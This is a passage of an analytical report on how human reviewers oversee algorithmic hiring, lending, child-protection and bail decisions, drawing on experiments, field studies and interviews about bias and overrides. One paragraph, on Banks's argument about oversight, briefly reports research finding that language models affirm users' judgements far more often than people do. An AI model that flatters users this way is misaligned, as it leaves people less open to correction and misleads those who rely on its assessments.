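The researchers first tried to make the fair models with a bias-correction toolkit, but it could not protect gender and nationality well enough at the same time, so they removed both variables (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, conference paper, 2024). Accuracy fell from about 91% to 85% in hiring and from 92% to 85% in lending. Income could still have acted as a proxy for gender.

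People could see the generic model's bias because the screen displayed a grade for each characteristic. A man might have two pluses next to his gender and a woman two minuses. The researchers also warned people that relying on this model could lead them to discriminate.

Even so, people followed the generic model as often as the fair one, and they followed neither closely. When the model's overall grades for two applicants were far apart, people chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

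| | Average result of chosen applicants | Average if people had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Lending, no model | 109.1 points repaid | – |
| Lending, generic model | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Lending, fair model | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Hiring, no model | 59.1 sums | – |
| Hiring, generic model | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Hiring, fair model | 59.9 | 61.2 |

People who chose unaided did no better than chance, and advice did not improve their results. The last column probably makes the models look better than they were, because the researchers did not test them on a separate set of applicants.

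The professionals had biases of their own. The report's estimates imply that the unaided group would choose a woman over an otherwise identical man about 54% of the time. Germans in that group would choose an Italian over an otherwise identical German about 44% of the time, and Italians would do so about 51% of the time. The next table shows how advice changed these preferences.

| | Generic model | Fair model |
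|---|---|---|
| Gender, all professionals | Weaker preference for women | Weaker preference for women |
| Gender, male professionals | Preference for men | No clear preference |
| Nationality | Fewer Italians chosen, with the larger change among Italian professionals | German professionals still preferred Germans |

The study's conference paper describes an overall switch to discrimination against women under the generic model, but the report's results chapter finds this switch only among male professionals.

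The generic model made the overall treatment of men and women more equal because its gender bias was the opposite of the professionals' own, but it made bias by nationality worse. Whether oversight corrects a biased model may therefore depend on who the overseers are. A company whose recruiters already preferred men could get a worse result from the same software.

Human overrides can make decisions unfair even when the model's recommendations are fair. Suppose a model recommends approving loans for 60 of 100 applicants in each of two groups. A loan officer rejects 5 of the recommended applicants in group A and 15 in group B, then approves 5 people in group A whom the model had rejected. The lender now approves 60 applicants in group A and 45 in group B, so the ratio of group B's approval rate to group A's falls from 1 to 0.75. A lender that tested only the model's recommendations would miss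 this disparity.

Gaudeul and colleagues also checked whether a model's advice gives prejudiced people a reliable baseline to adjust, and so helps them discriminate more precisely. They found no sign of this. People's stated preferences for men, women, Germans or Italians affected their choices about equally with and without a model.

The professionals had little insight into their own behaviour. They rated the two models as equally fair, although the researchers had told them which kind of model they were using. People who said they relied on the advice were no more likely to follow it. An employer therefore can't find out how well oversight works by asking its staff. It needs records of what the model recommended and what the staff decided.

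Interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest why they might not challenge a biased system. They saw their job as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to question its guidelines. They thought they were better than a model at judging individual circumstances and qualities such as interview performance. But they wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

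Thirteen volunteers can't show how common these views are, but an employer could easily act on the request for guidance. For example, it could tell staff to override a model when a document contradicts its data, and to get a colleague's agreement before overriding it because of an impression from an interview.

### Biased advice on résumés

Biased advice had a much larger effect in a US experiment. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed how 528 people recruited online screened résumés for 16 jobs. Half the jobs were well paid, such as construction manager, and half were poorly paid, such as housekeeper.

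Each list had five candidates. Two were white, two belonged to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Separate raters had judged the work histories of the other four about equally good. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Unless they chose the unqualified candidate, they had to pick two people from one racial group and one from the other.

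Each participant screened one list of candidates without advice, then three with recommendations that were even-handed, moderately biased or completely biased. To set the moderate bias, the researchers measured how strongly three real language models favoured white candidates, then used those rates or reversed them. They excluded lists on which someone chose the unqualified candidate, and some on which an error had affected the recommendations, which left 1,526 lists.

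The table compares how often the advice and the participants favoured white candidates.

| Advice | Advice, well-paid jobs | People, well-paid jobs | Advice, poorly paid jobs | People, poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Completely favours white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
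| Moderately favours the other group | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Completely favours the other group | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

People chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice. When the advice was moderately biased, their choices did not differ significantly from it. When it was completely biased, their choices did differ significantly, but they still followed it 85–91% of the time.

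The selection-rate ratios show that participants corrected little of the bias. Always following advice that completely favoured white candidates would mean choosing both white candidates and one of the other two, a ratio of 0.5. For well-paid jobs, the participants' choices gave a ratio of about 0.58. When the advice moderately favoured white candidates, following it would give a ratio of 0.73, and the participants' choices gave 0.71. All of these ratios are below four-fifths, while the ratio for unaided choices was 0.99.

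Participants followed the advice even when they thought it was poor. When advice for well-paid jobs completely favoured non-white candidates, participants who rated its quality as poor were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates than without advice.

Participants who said the model's advice was unimportant to them resisted it only when it fitted common stereotypes, such as by favouring white candidates for well-paid jobs. Advice that was completely biased in this way changed their choices by 4% on average, compared with 49.3% when it was completely biased against the stereotypes. They may have been watching only for the bias they expected.

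Recruiters may follow biased advice less often than the participants in this experiment did. The recommendations were simulated, the participants were not professional recruiters, and no one's job depended on the result. The four qualified candidates were also about equally good, so participants could use the advice to break a tie, which is not clearly automation bias. Recruiters might resist more if the model recommended someone plainly worse.

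But tie-breaking can still be discriminatory when many candidates are similar. The participants also had little chance to recognise a pattern, since each saw only one list with completely biased advice. If a model recommends two white candidates for one job, they may simply both be good, so someone has to look across many lists to tell whether the model is biased.

It is unclear why these people followed advice so much more closely than the European professionals. The professionals earned more for choosing well, compared applicants who differed visibly in income and education, and had just stated their own preferences. The Americans had a time limit and nearly identical candidates. Either experiment could be the better guide to a particular workplace, depending on how rushed its staff are and how much the applicants differ.

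### Making reviewers more independent

One possible remedy is to have reviewers record a judgement before they see the model's advice. Neither experiment tested this, because participants saw the applicants and the recommendations together. The example of the invented lender shows how much difference it could make.

The lender's model rejects 350 applicants a month, including 60 good borrowers in each group. Suppose an officer working alone judges 75% of these cases correctly. If she decides first and keeps to her decision, she approves 45 good borrowers in each group. The share of good borrowers rejected falls from 12.5% to about 3% in group A and from 25% to about 6% in group B.

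Now suppose she sees the recommendation first, and it changes her mind in four out of five cases where she would have disagreed. She then overturns the rejections of only 9 good borrowers in each group, and the rejection rates fall to about 11% and 21%.

If the officer kept to her own decisions, she would also approve about 58 people who would default, compared with about 12 if she saw the advice first. The lender could instead send all of the roughly 148 cases where she and the model disagree to a second officer. That would take time, but it would use the first officer's judgement without letting her overrule the model alone.

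Explanations are another common proposal. Wilson and colleagues describe earlier research in which some types of explanation reduced over-reliance, and explanations were more valuable when the task was hard. In the European experiment, the generic model's screen showed separate grades for gender and nationality, but people followed its advice as often as the fair model's. Showing people that a model uses gender therefore isn't enough to make them reject its advice. We can't tell whether people would have followed either model more without the grades, because everyone who received advice saw grades for the characteristics their model used.

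Reviewers may do better if they can see a pattern of bias in the model's advice. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which 260 people received biased advice while assessing German and Turkish candidates. People relied on the advice less when they noticed its bias. An employer could make bias easier to notice by showing recruiters, alongside the current recommendation, how often the model has recommended candidates from each group over the past month.

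Feedback could also help, and the European professionals asked for it. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend telling people about their own performance and biases, but did not test whether this works. In lending, feedback would arrive months later and only for approved applicants. An officer who heard only about defaults could become more cautious with everyone, including good borrowers whom the model rejects.

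Wilson and colleagues tested an exercise that resembles some workplace bias training. Participants took an implicit association test, which lasted about five minutes, either before or after screening résumés. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into pairs of categories, such as a racial group and high or low status.

Taking it first increased choices that went against stereotypes by up to 13%. For example, people favoured Black candidates for well-paid jobs 13% more often. The order of the tasks had a significant overall effect that depended on the type of job, but no individual comparison was significant, so the 13% figure is only suggestive.

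People's scores on the test did not predict their choices, so it is doubtful that the test taught them to recognise a biased model. Any benefit may have come from being reminded of stereotypes. If a model favoured the group that stereotypes disadvantage, the reminder could push people further towards the model's choices.

Of the remedies, giving reviewers more time per case adds the most work. Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute for each qualified résumé to match the pace of real screening. They did not vary that time, so their study did not test whether more of it helps. If the lender's officer spent 20 minutes on each rejection instead of ten, her monthly workload would rise from 58 hours to about 117. The extra time would help if she used it to check a payslip or phone an applicant, but rereading the same facts might only make her more confident in the recommendation.

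A lender can measure whether any of these remedies works by adding unmarked copies of closed cases with known errors to its officers' queues and counting how many they catch. About 100 such cases would be enough to estimate the catch rate to within ten percentage points. Because the cases are copies, a missed error does not affect a real applicant.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green argues more broadly that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can make matters worse. A promise of human oversight can make a flawed or controversial algorithm seem acceptable, so a government adopts it without fixing its problems. When the algorithm causes harm, the blame can fall on the front-line worker who failed to override it rather than on the officials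 who chose it or the company that sold it.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. This amounts to a gate at the project level, with the burden of proof on the agency.

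The two experiments support Green's doubts about people's ability to supervise a model's decisions. They can't test the claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems, because that depends on what governments would have done without the rules. Colorado's switch from project reviews to human review of individual decisions is consistent with that claim. But the EU's AI Act requires both kinds of review, so legislators don't have to choose between them.

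Green's alternative could also fail if an agency submitted a weak study of its own staff, because the public may not have the expertise to challenge it. Requiring approval would be a stronger check than Canada's peer reviews, whose recommendations departments can reject, but it would delay harmless systems unless a trigger exempted them.

Wilson and colleagues want to keep people involved in hiring despite their results. They argue that people are flexible, can be held accountable and can make the moral judgements that high-stakes decisions need. They also note the common argument that people can give reasons which an applicant can challenge.

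The argument from flexibility is strongest when the person knows something that the model doesn't. The European researchers deliberately gave the professionals and the models the same information, and the American participants had only the résumés, so neither experiment tested one of the main reasons to involve a person. A loan officer with a recent payslip can correct an outdated salary even if she is poor at estimating the risk of default from the data the model has.

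This is also a reason to keep an appeals process. An applicant who appeals can supply the missing fact, which gives the reviewer a specific claim to check. But the officer responsible for a decision can be accountable for it only if they have enough time and authority to change it. Otherwise, applicants can complain to that officer but can't get the decision changed.

Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues by contrast for letting people override models less. He claims that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so ignore a model's advice when it would help most. He recommends that people who know they have this weakness commit in advance to following the model.

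The European results partly support this. If the professionals had always followed the fair model, they would have chosen better applicants and would not have added their own preference for one nationality. Always following the generic model would have produced the best results for the lender or employer, but would also have reproduced the model's full bias towards men and Germans. Committing to follow a model therefore makes sense only after a project review has established that the model is accurate and fair, and the commitment should allow exceptions for new facts about an individual.

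### Responsibility for the whole process

Financial regulators have begun to express similar doubts, mainly because AI now does more work, faster. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider checks on individual outputs of generative AI inadequate. They put more weight on keeping someone responsible for the whole process.

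In June 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent was "unlikely to be realistic", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns*. She was discussing the financial stability risks of agents that trade and make payments, not bias, but her point about volume also applies to a lender whose agents make thousands of small decisions before an officer sees an application.

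In meetings summarised by the Bank of England (2026), several financial firms also called for more testing and monitoring of whole AI systems, and for limits on what those systems can do. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), one member suggested that errors may become so hard to detect that firms will have to monitor a system's components in real time. These are opinions, and firms have an interest in replacing slow manual checks with cheaper ones. To detect bias, monitoring would have to include results by group, because a system can stay within every operational limit and still reject one group's good borrowers twice as often as another's.

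Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships between people. Drawing on studies of professional work, she says people develop expertise together, so someone who works alone with a model may gradually lose the ability to question it. A convincing score or a fluent answer can discourage someone from asking a colleague. She cites research in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and suggests that software that keeps agreeing with users may make them less willing to accept criticism.

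She made a related argument about courts in *Judges-in-the-loop* (2026), which concludes that overseeing high-risk systems is too large a task for judges alone. She proposes that the professionals who use a model work with each other and with its developers, for example by helping to select and correct data or by monitoring the model together.

The experiments described here can't test Banks's theory because their participants all worked alone. The theory does cover feedback to developers, which individual overrides leave out. A loan officer who keeps correcting the same outdated salary field helps one applicant at a time, but if she tells the developers, they can fix the field for everyone. A lender could have officers give a reason for each override and review those reasons with the developers every month.

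## Field studies of deployed systems

Officials who use a model at work often have information about a case that the model lacks, unlike the recruiters and lenders in those experiments. Field researchers compare these officials' decisions with the model's recommendations, or with decisions that officials made without the model. The studies below come from American child-protection hotlines and criminal courts, where fairly simple models calculate risk scores from past records.

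When officials could override the model, racial gaps narrowed in some of these places and widened in others. The findings differ partly because the researchers made different comparisons. Officials using a score can produce a smaller gap than the score alone would, but a larger one than they produced before they had the score.

### A child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone reports possible child neglect, a call screener gathers information about the family and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. The tool scores the report from 1 to 20, using county records such as earlier reports and arrests. Its first version predicted whether the agency would later remove the child from home, and whether someone would report the child again. When the predicted risk of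 removal is in the highest range, the default is to investigate, and closing the report requires a supervisor's approval.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the workers' decisions with a rule that would have had the county investigate every child who scored 15 or more. The rule would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between Black and white children, while the workers' decisions produced a gap of 9 points. After county staff pointed out errors in the data and supplied a corrected set, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated every calculation in an *Extended Analysis* of the paper.

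| Corrected data | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool, 2015–16 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Score alone, 2016–18 (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

If avoiding an investigation counts as the favourable outcome, the selection-rate ratio was 0.88 with the workers and would have been 0.64 with the score alone. Treating avoidance as favourable is a simplification, because an investigation can also bring help to a child who needs it.

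Under the rule, the county would have investigated about 59% of these children, while the workers investigated about 47%, which might explain part of the difference. But a stricter rule would not have matched the workers' racial gap either. If the county had investigated only the children whom the tool flagged for mandatory investigation, it would have investigated 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 points.

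The workers did not narrow the gap by giving Black families the benefit of the doubt. The next table, calculated from percentages in Cheng and colleagues' original data, shows how often the workers overrode each kind of recommendation.

| Original data | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone would investigate | 71% | 51% |
| Workers closed the report anyway | 31% of these | 35% of these |
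| Score alone would not investigate | 29% | 49% |
| Workers investigated anyway | 45% of these | 40% of these |
| Workers investigated overall | 62% | 53% |

Whether or not the score recommended an investigation, workers were slightly more likely to investigate a Black child. The overall gap still shrank because they overrode so many recommendations in both directions, which moved both groups' investigation rates towards the middle. If they had chosen cases to override at random, reversing a third of the recommended investigations and 42% of the other recommendations in both groups, the gap would have fallen from 20 points to about 5. A narrower gap than the score's is therefore weak evidence that the workers overrode the right cases.

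A technical fault provides better evidence. For more than a year after launch, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool sometimes showed scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores shown with the correct ones. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could read the county's records themselves and had heard the caller's account, so they could notice, for example, that a low score didn't fit a family with a long history.

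Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so this was a mild test. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that introducing the tool did not significantly change disparities by race or income. Workers can therefore correct errors without changing the gap between groups if the errors affect both groups about equally.

Cheng and colleagues interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors in 2021 about why they disagreed with the tool. One reason was that the score didn't properly account for the current allegation. One family scored 20, the maximum, but the screener saw no point in an investigation because the child was already in custody. Nine of the 13 thought the tool overrated the risk for families with long public records and underrated it for others. The county's data doesn't show, for instance, that a parent sees a private therapist. Black families in the county tend to have more public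 records, so correcting for this would narrow the racial gap even if nobody considered race.

Staff also objected to the outcomes the model predicted, one of which was a repeat report. Divorced parents sometimes report each other out of spite, so a second report is a poor sign of harm. The designers stopped predicting repeat reports in 2018. The people who answer the phones could have raised the same objection before the launch if a project review had included them.

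### Did the tool change what workers did before?

The comparison with the score alone does not show what the workers would have done without any tool. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) addresses this with 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool.

Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. Afterwards, the gap fell by 3.3 points, or 31%. Among reports with the same score, after adjusting for allegation type and other details, it fell by 3.1 points from 6.4. The gap narrowed most, by 6 points or 65%, at scores of 18 to 20, where the county restricted its workers' discretion by having most reports investigated by default.

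This is consistent with the finding that workers narrowed the score's gap. The score alone would have produced a wide gap because Black families had higher scores on average. Workers deciding on their own had treated families with the same score differently, and the default reduced that difference.

The overall change is less certain than the change at high scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the overall gap grew again in later years, while the gap at high scores stayed smaller. Stapleton and colleagues' corrected figures, which cover a shorter period and count children instead of reports, show almost no change in the overall gap, from 7.8 points before the tool to 7.1 after it. A simple before-and-after comparison also can't rule out other causes, such as a change in local policy.

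A racial gap in investigations can narrow because an agency investigates fewer Black families or more white ones. Rittenhouse and colleagues measured how often workers closed a report involving a child who entered foster care within six months. This fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of reports involving white children, and from 3.02% to 2.70% of those involving Black children. The larger relative fall for white children suggests that workers had previously overlooked some white children at high risk.

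### The outcomes nobody sees

To judge an override, we need to know what would have happened without it, but officials usually see outcomes only for people who received one of the two decisions. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem.

Suppose a judge and a model consider the same 100 defendants, and each would release 60. They agree on 80. Of the other 20, the judge releases 10 whom the model would detain and detains 10 whom the model would release. Three of those 10 released defendants fail to appear in court. The model's choices were better if fewer than 3 of the 10 detained defendants would have failed to appear, and worse if more than 3 would have. Court records can't show which is true, because those 10 were in jail and could not miss a court date.

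The same gap in the records can hide discrimination or make sound judgement look like discrimination. If 8 of the 10 people whom the judge detained against advice were Black, the judge may have been biased or may have known a good reason to detain those 8. Employers have the same problem because they see only the work of people they hire. The European hiring experiment avoided this problem because the researchers had measured every applicant's performance in advance.

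In child protection, a decision to investigate also changes the outcome by making removal more likely, because the agency that investigates is the one that can remove the child. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as correct if the agency removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. By that measure, the score alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the score and 50.4% for the workers. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate.

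Researchers can estimate some missing outcomes if cases reach officials roughly at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 50 of 100 defendants and 5 miss court, while a lenient judge releases 70 of 100 similar defendants and 11 miss court. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, the extra 20 people account for 6 missed appearances. About 30% of the defendants on whom the judges differ would therefore miss court if released, compared with 10% of those both would release. The method can't estimate the rate for the 30 defendants both judges would detain.

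Another solution is to use an outcome recorded for everyone, whatever the official decided. A trial in Colorado did this with hospital records.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied 4,681 children reported to a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a randomly chosen half or so of the families, the team could see a model's score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would remove the child from home within two years. The model did not use race or the current allegation. Workers could ignore the score, but their notes show they looked at it in at least 73% of decisions where it was available.

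Children whose teams had the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. On its own, this result falls slightly short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also improved, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

When teams saw the score, they shifted investigations towards children who were at higher risk in ways the score didn't capture. They didn't investigate more families, or investigate high-scoring children more often. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% otherwise. The children whom teams decided not to investigate after seeing the score also had fewer hospital visits later.

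The racial result is large but rests on very few children. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a low-risk Black child than another child at similar risk, but with it the rates were about the same. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. With 23 children, an observed rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Across all Black children, the investigation rate fell by 13 points with the score, but that estimate was also imprecise.

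Gaps in later harm between Black, Hispanic, female or low-income children and others fell by roughly half or more, but in the February 2026 version of the paper these changes are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions reported strong statistical evidence for the changes, which Grimon and Mills traced to an error in how they had used their software.

The researchers could not test the score without workers' involvement because state law requires an investigation of some allegations, such as clear reports of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and a low score. They instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Under this rule, the county would have investigated Hispanic and low-income children significantly more often than workers without the score did.

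Estimating harm under that rule raised the selective-labels problem again. If workers had investigated a child but the rule would not have, nobody knows how the child would have fared without the visit. Grimon and Mills assumed that the child would have been no worse off without it, which favours the rule. Even so, workers with the score did about as well as the rule or slightly better across a realistic range of assumptions about how much an investigation helps.

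### Judges who override bail and sentencing advice

The evidence from courts is less encouraging. Since 1976, Kentucky has used a risk assessment for defendants awaiting trial. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* reproduces the version that took effect in March 2011, in which staff add up points for facts about the defendant. A total of 0–5 means low risk, 6–13 moderate and 14–24 high.

In a 2019 study, the economist Alex Albright examined how judges used the resulting recommendations. As Cheng and colleagues summarise it, judges' bail decisions became more racially unequal than before, and more unequal than the recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe two causes. Judges overrode recommendations for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants more often if the defendant was Black, and judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely.

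The second cause can widen a gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose judges in one county follow 90% of recommendations to release someone without bail money, and judges in another follow 60%. If the first county handles 80% of the white defendants with that recommendation and 30% of the Black defendants with it, 84% of the white defendants and 69% of the Black defendants would be released without bail money. Reviewing each judge's overrides by race would not reveal the cause of this gap, so a reviewer would also have to compare courts.

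*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares bail decisions made with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. A lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. The results are consistent with the explanation that a recommendation protects the judge from blame if a released defendant reoffends. Judges may therefore follow good recommendations for a reason unrelated to their accuracy, and might follow bad ones for the same reason.

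In Virginia, judges received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores changed sentences but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. Judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggests that they had other aims. For example, a judge might give a 19-year-old a shorter sentence because of his youth, although young people reoffend more often. Such an override seems to waste the prediction of reoffending, but the judge may have good moral reasons for it. The risk scores themselves also differed by race, according to an announcement of a 2021 lecture on the study (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote*, 2021).

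Averages also hide differences between judges. A 2018 American Constitution Society brief on Kentucky and Virginia reported that judges varied tremendously in how closely they followed algorithmic recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, measured whether departing from the recommendations helped, using pretrial decisions in one US city from October 2016 onwards. It used methods designed for the selective-labels problem.

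Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Banning overrides would lose the good judgement of that 10%, but encouraging all judges to use their discretion would probably make a court's decisions worse. Small trials can't show this variation between judges. Kosuke Imai and colleagues' randomised trial of a pretrial score, for instance, covered only one judge, as Grimon and Mills note.

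### When overrides help

The direction of the overrides explains part of the contrast between Allegheny and Kentucky. Allegheny's workers reversed many recommendations in both directions, which almost automatically brings groups closer together. In Kentucky, the advice that judges overrode was mostly lenient. Suppose a tool recommends release without bail money for 85% of white defendants and 80% of Black defendants, and judges reject 20% of those recommendations for white defendants and 30% for Black defendants. If judges never override in the other direction, 68% of white defendants and 56% of Black defendants go free without paying, and the gap grows from 5 points to 12.

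The two places are more alike than the headline results suggest, because in both, officials tended to be harsher towards Black people than towards others who had received the same recommendation. An organisation that monitors overrides should compare groups within each recommendation as well as overall, and count harsher and more lenient overrides separately.

The best-supported explanation for why some officials chose the right cases to override is that they had relevant information the model lacked. The Colorado model summarised a family's past, and the workers had just heard what was happening now. When they could see the score, their notes more often mentioned family structure, such as siblings and custody, and used words about time, such as "new" and "prior". The score seems to have saved them from piecing together the history, so they could consider what had changed. The county had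 also used examples to teach them exactly what the model left out.

Having information that an algorithm lacks doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will improve on its decisions. Judges know things about a case that a risk score leaves out, yet most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study overrode the algorithm no better than chance. A defendant's manner in court, for example, may seem informative without predicting whether he will return.

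It is harder to tell whether more time helps, because none of these studies varied it deliberately. In Colorado, most of the reduction in harm came from difficult cases, including the quarter or so that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. Harder cases tend to take longer to discuss, so the extra time may not have caused the improvement. Discussions took about as long with the score as without it. Officials can evidently work quickly and well if the model does the tedious part.

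The Colorado teams also used a lot of staff time, since a 15-minute discussion among five people takes 75 minutes of it. If the invented lender reviewed all 350 of its monthly rejections this way, it would need about 440 hours, compared with 58 for one officer working alone. Holding team discussions only for the roughly 148 cases where the officer disagrees with the model would take 185 hours. Larger teams in Colorado showed greater improvements in equity on some measures, but the county didn't assign team sizes at random, so this is only weak evidence that the extra staff time is worthwhile.

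Feedback can't explain the good results in Allegheny. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that its call screeners never learned what happened to the families, whether or not anyone investigated. The screeners still recognised many wrong scores, probably because they could see at once when a score didn't match a file. Judges have to predict what defendants will do, and people can't learn how well they predict without seeing outcomes. Feedback might therefore help judges more, but it would be one-sided, because no one can tell them whether a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

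Public scrutiny can make officials follow an algorithm more often without noticeably improving their decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examined judges who faced competitive partisan elections. The study found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants in the weeks just before the vote, but returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

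Allegheny's version of accountability worked better. A supervisor could close a report that the tool had flagged for mandatory investigation only by approving the override and documenting the reason. Supervisors still closed the report for 21% of the flagged children in Cheng and colleagues' original data, so the score wasn't binding in practice. Allegheny's approach may have worked better because a supervisor examines the reason for an override before anyone knows how the case will turn out, while voters hear mainly about releases that ended badly.

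The county's safeguard covers only one kind of override. Workers need approval to close a high-risk report but not to investigate a low-risk one. In the Colorado trial, the main racial problem was unnecessary investigations of low-risk Black families. A lender with a similar rule might require a second signature to approve someone the model rejects, but not to reject someone it approves. Officers could then turn away good borrowers from one group without anyone asking why. Requiring a reason for overrides in both directions would add work, but it would cover those most likely to go unnoticed.

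A lender could also find out which of its officers resemble the useful tenth of judges. It would need about 85 overrides with known outcomes to distinguish an officer whose overrides are right 65% of the time from one who is guessing. To see any outcomes for rejected applicants, the lender would again need to approve a random sample of them.

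## Interviews, code records and delivery data on speed

Most of the checks described so far take somebody's time, so a team with a release date may skip them. Interviews can show how much pressure people feel, code repositories can show what teams check, and surveys of software teams can show whether approvals slow releases. None of these sources measures how long a review for bias delays a machine-learning project, so a manager has to estimate the delay from all three.

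### What practitioners say about deadlines

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267 for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Practitioners cared most about collecting better data, while researchers concentrated on correcting algorithms. In *Co-Designing Checklists* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues found that fairness work often depended on individual advocates. Rakova, Yang and colleagues described company incentives that worked against such efforts in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021).

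Later studies linked the problem more directly to speed. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2022), by Madaio, Egede and colleagues, named the drive to deploy at scale as an obstacle. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues reported that ethics staff struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches.

Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 software practitioners across 23 countries for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*. Their projects still frequently put fairness behind model performance, deadlines and missing features. As well as time pressure, the practitioners described obstacles such as unclear definitions, too few suitable measures and poor data, and some at first confused fairness with accuracy.

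Unclear definitions also take up time. Boufaied and colleagues cite a sample requirement that a loan system treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". A developer can't test that, and a lender can hardly ignore applicants' finances. The team and its reviewer would argue about its meaning after the model was finished. If they had agreed at the start that no group's selection-rate ratio may fall below 0.8, a computer could check the model in seconds.

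Interviews record how people felt about time pressure but don't measure how long their work took. It is also easier to tell a researcher "There was no time" than "I didn't think of it". In the Retrograde experiment and Dong and colleagues' study, participants rarely compared errors between groups unless prompted, even though they had no product to launch, which suggests that people often don't think to do so.

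Practitioners' own writing is consistent with this. For *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025) collected 65 blog posts, reports and technical articles and sorted 202 excerpts on how teams manage fairness by topic. The table shows the five most common topics.

| Topic | Excerpts | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Model training and bias correction | 55 | 23 |
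| Monitoring and evaluation | 31 | 22 |
| Collecting and preparing data | 30 | 19 |
| Requirements and policy | 14 | 10 |
| Fairness testing | 9 | 7 |

These writers mostly deal with fairness during or after model building, but they most often blame data when fairness fails (112 of 231 excerpts on causes). The first row of the table includes some work on data, such as re-sampling, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks. The counts also measure what people write about, which may differ from what they do.

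### What teams record in their code

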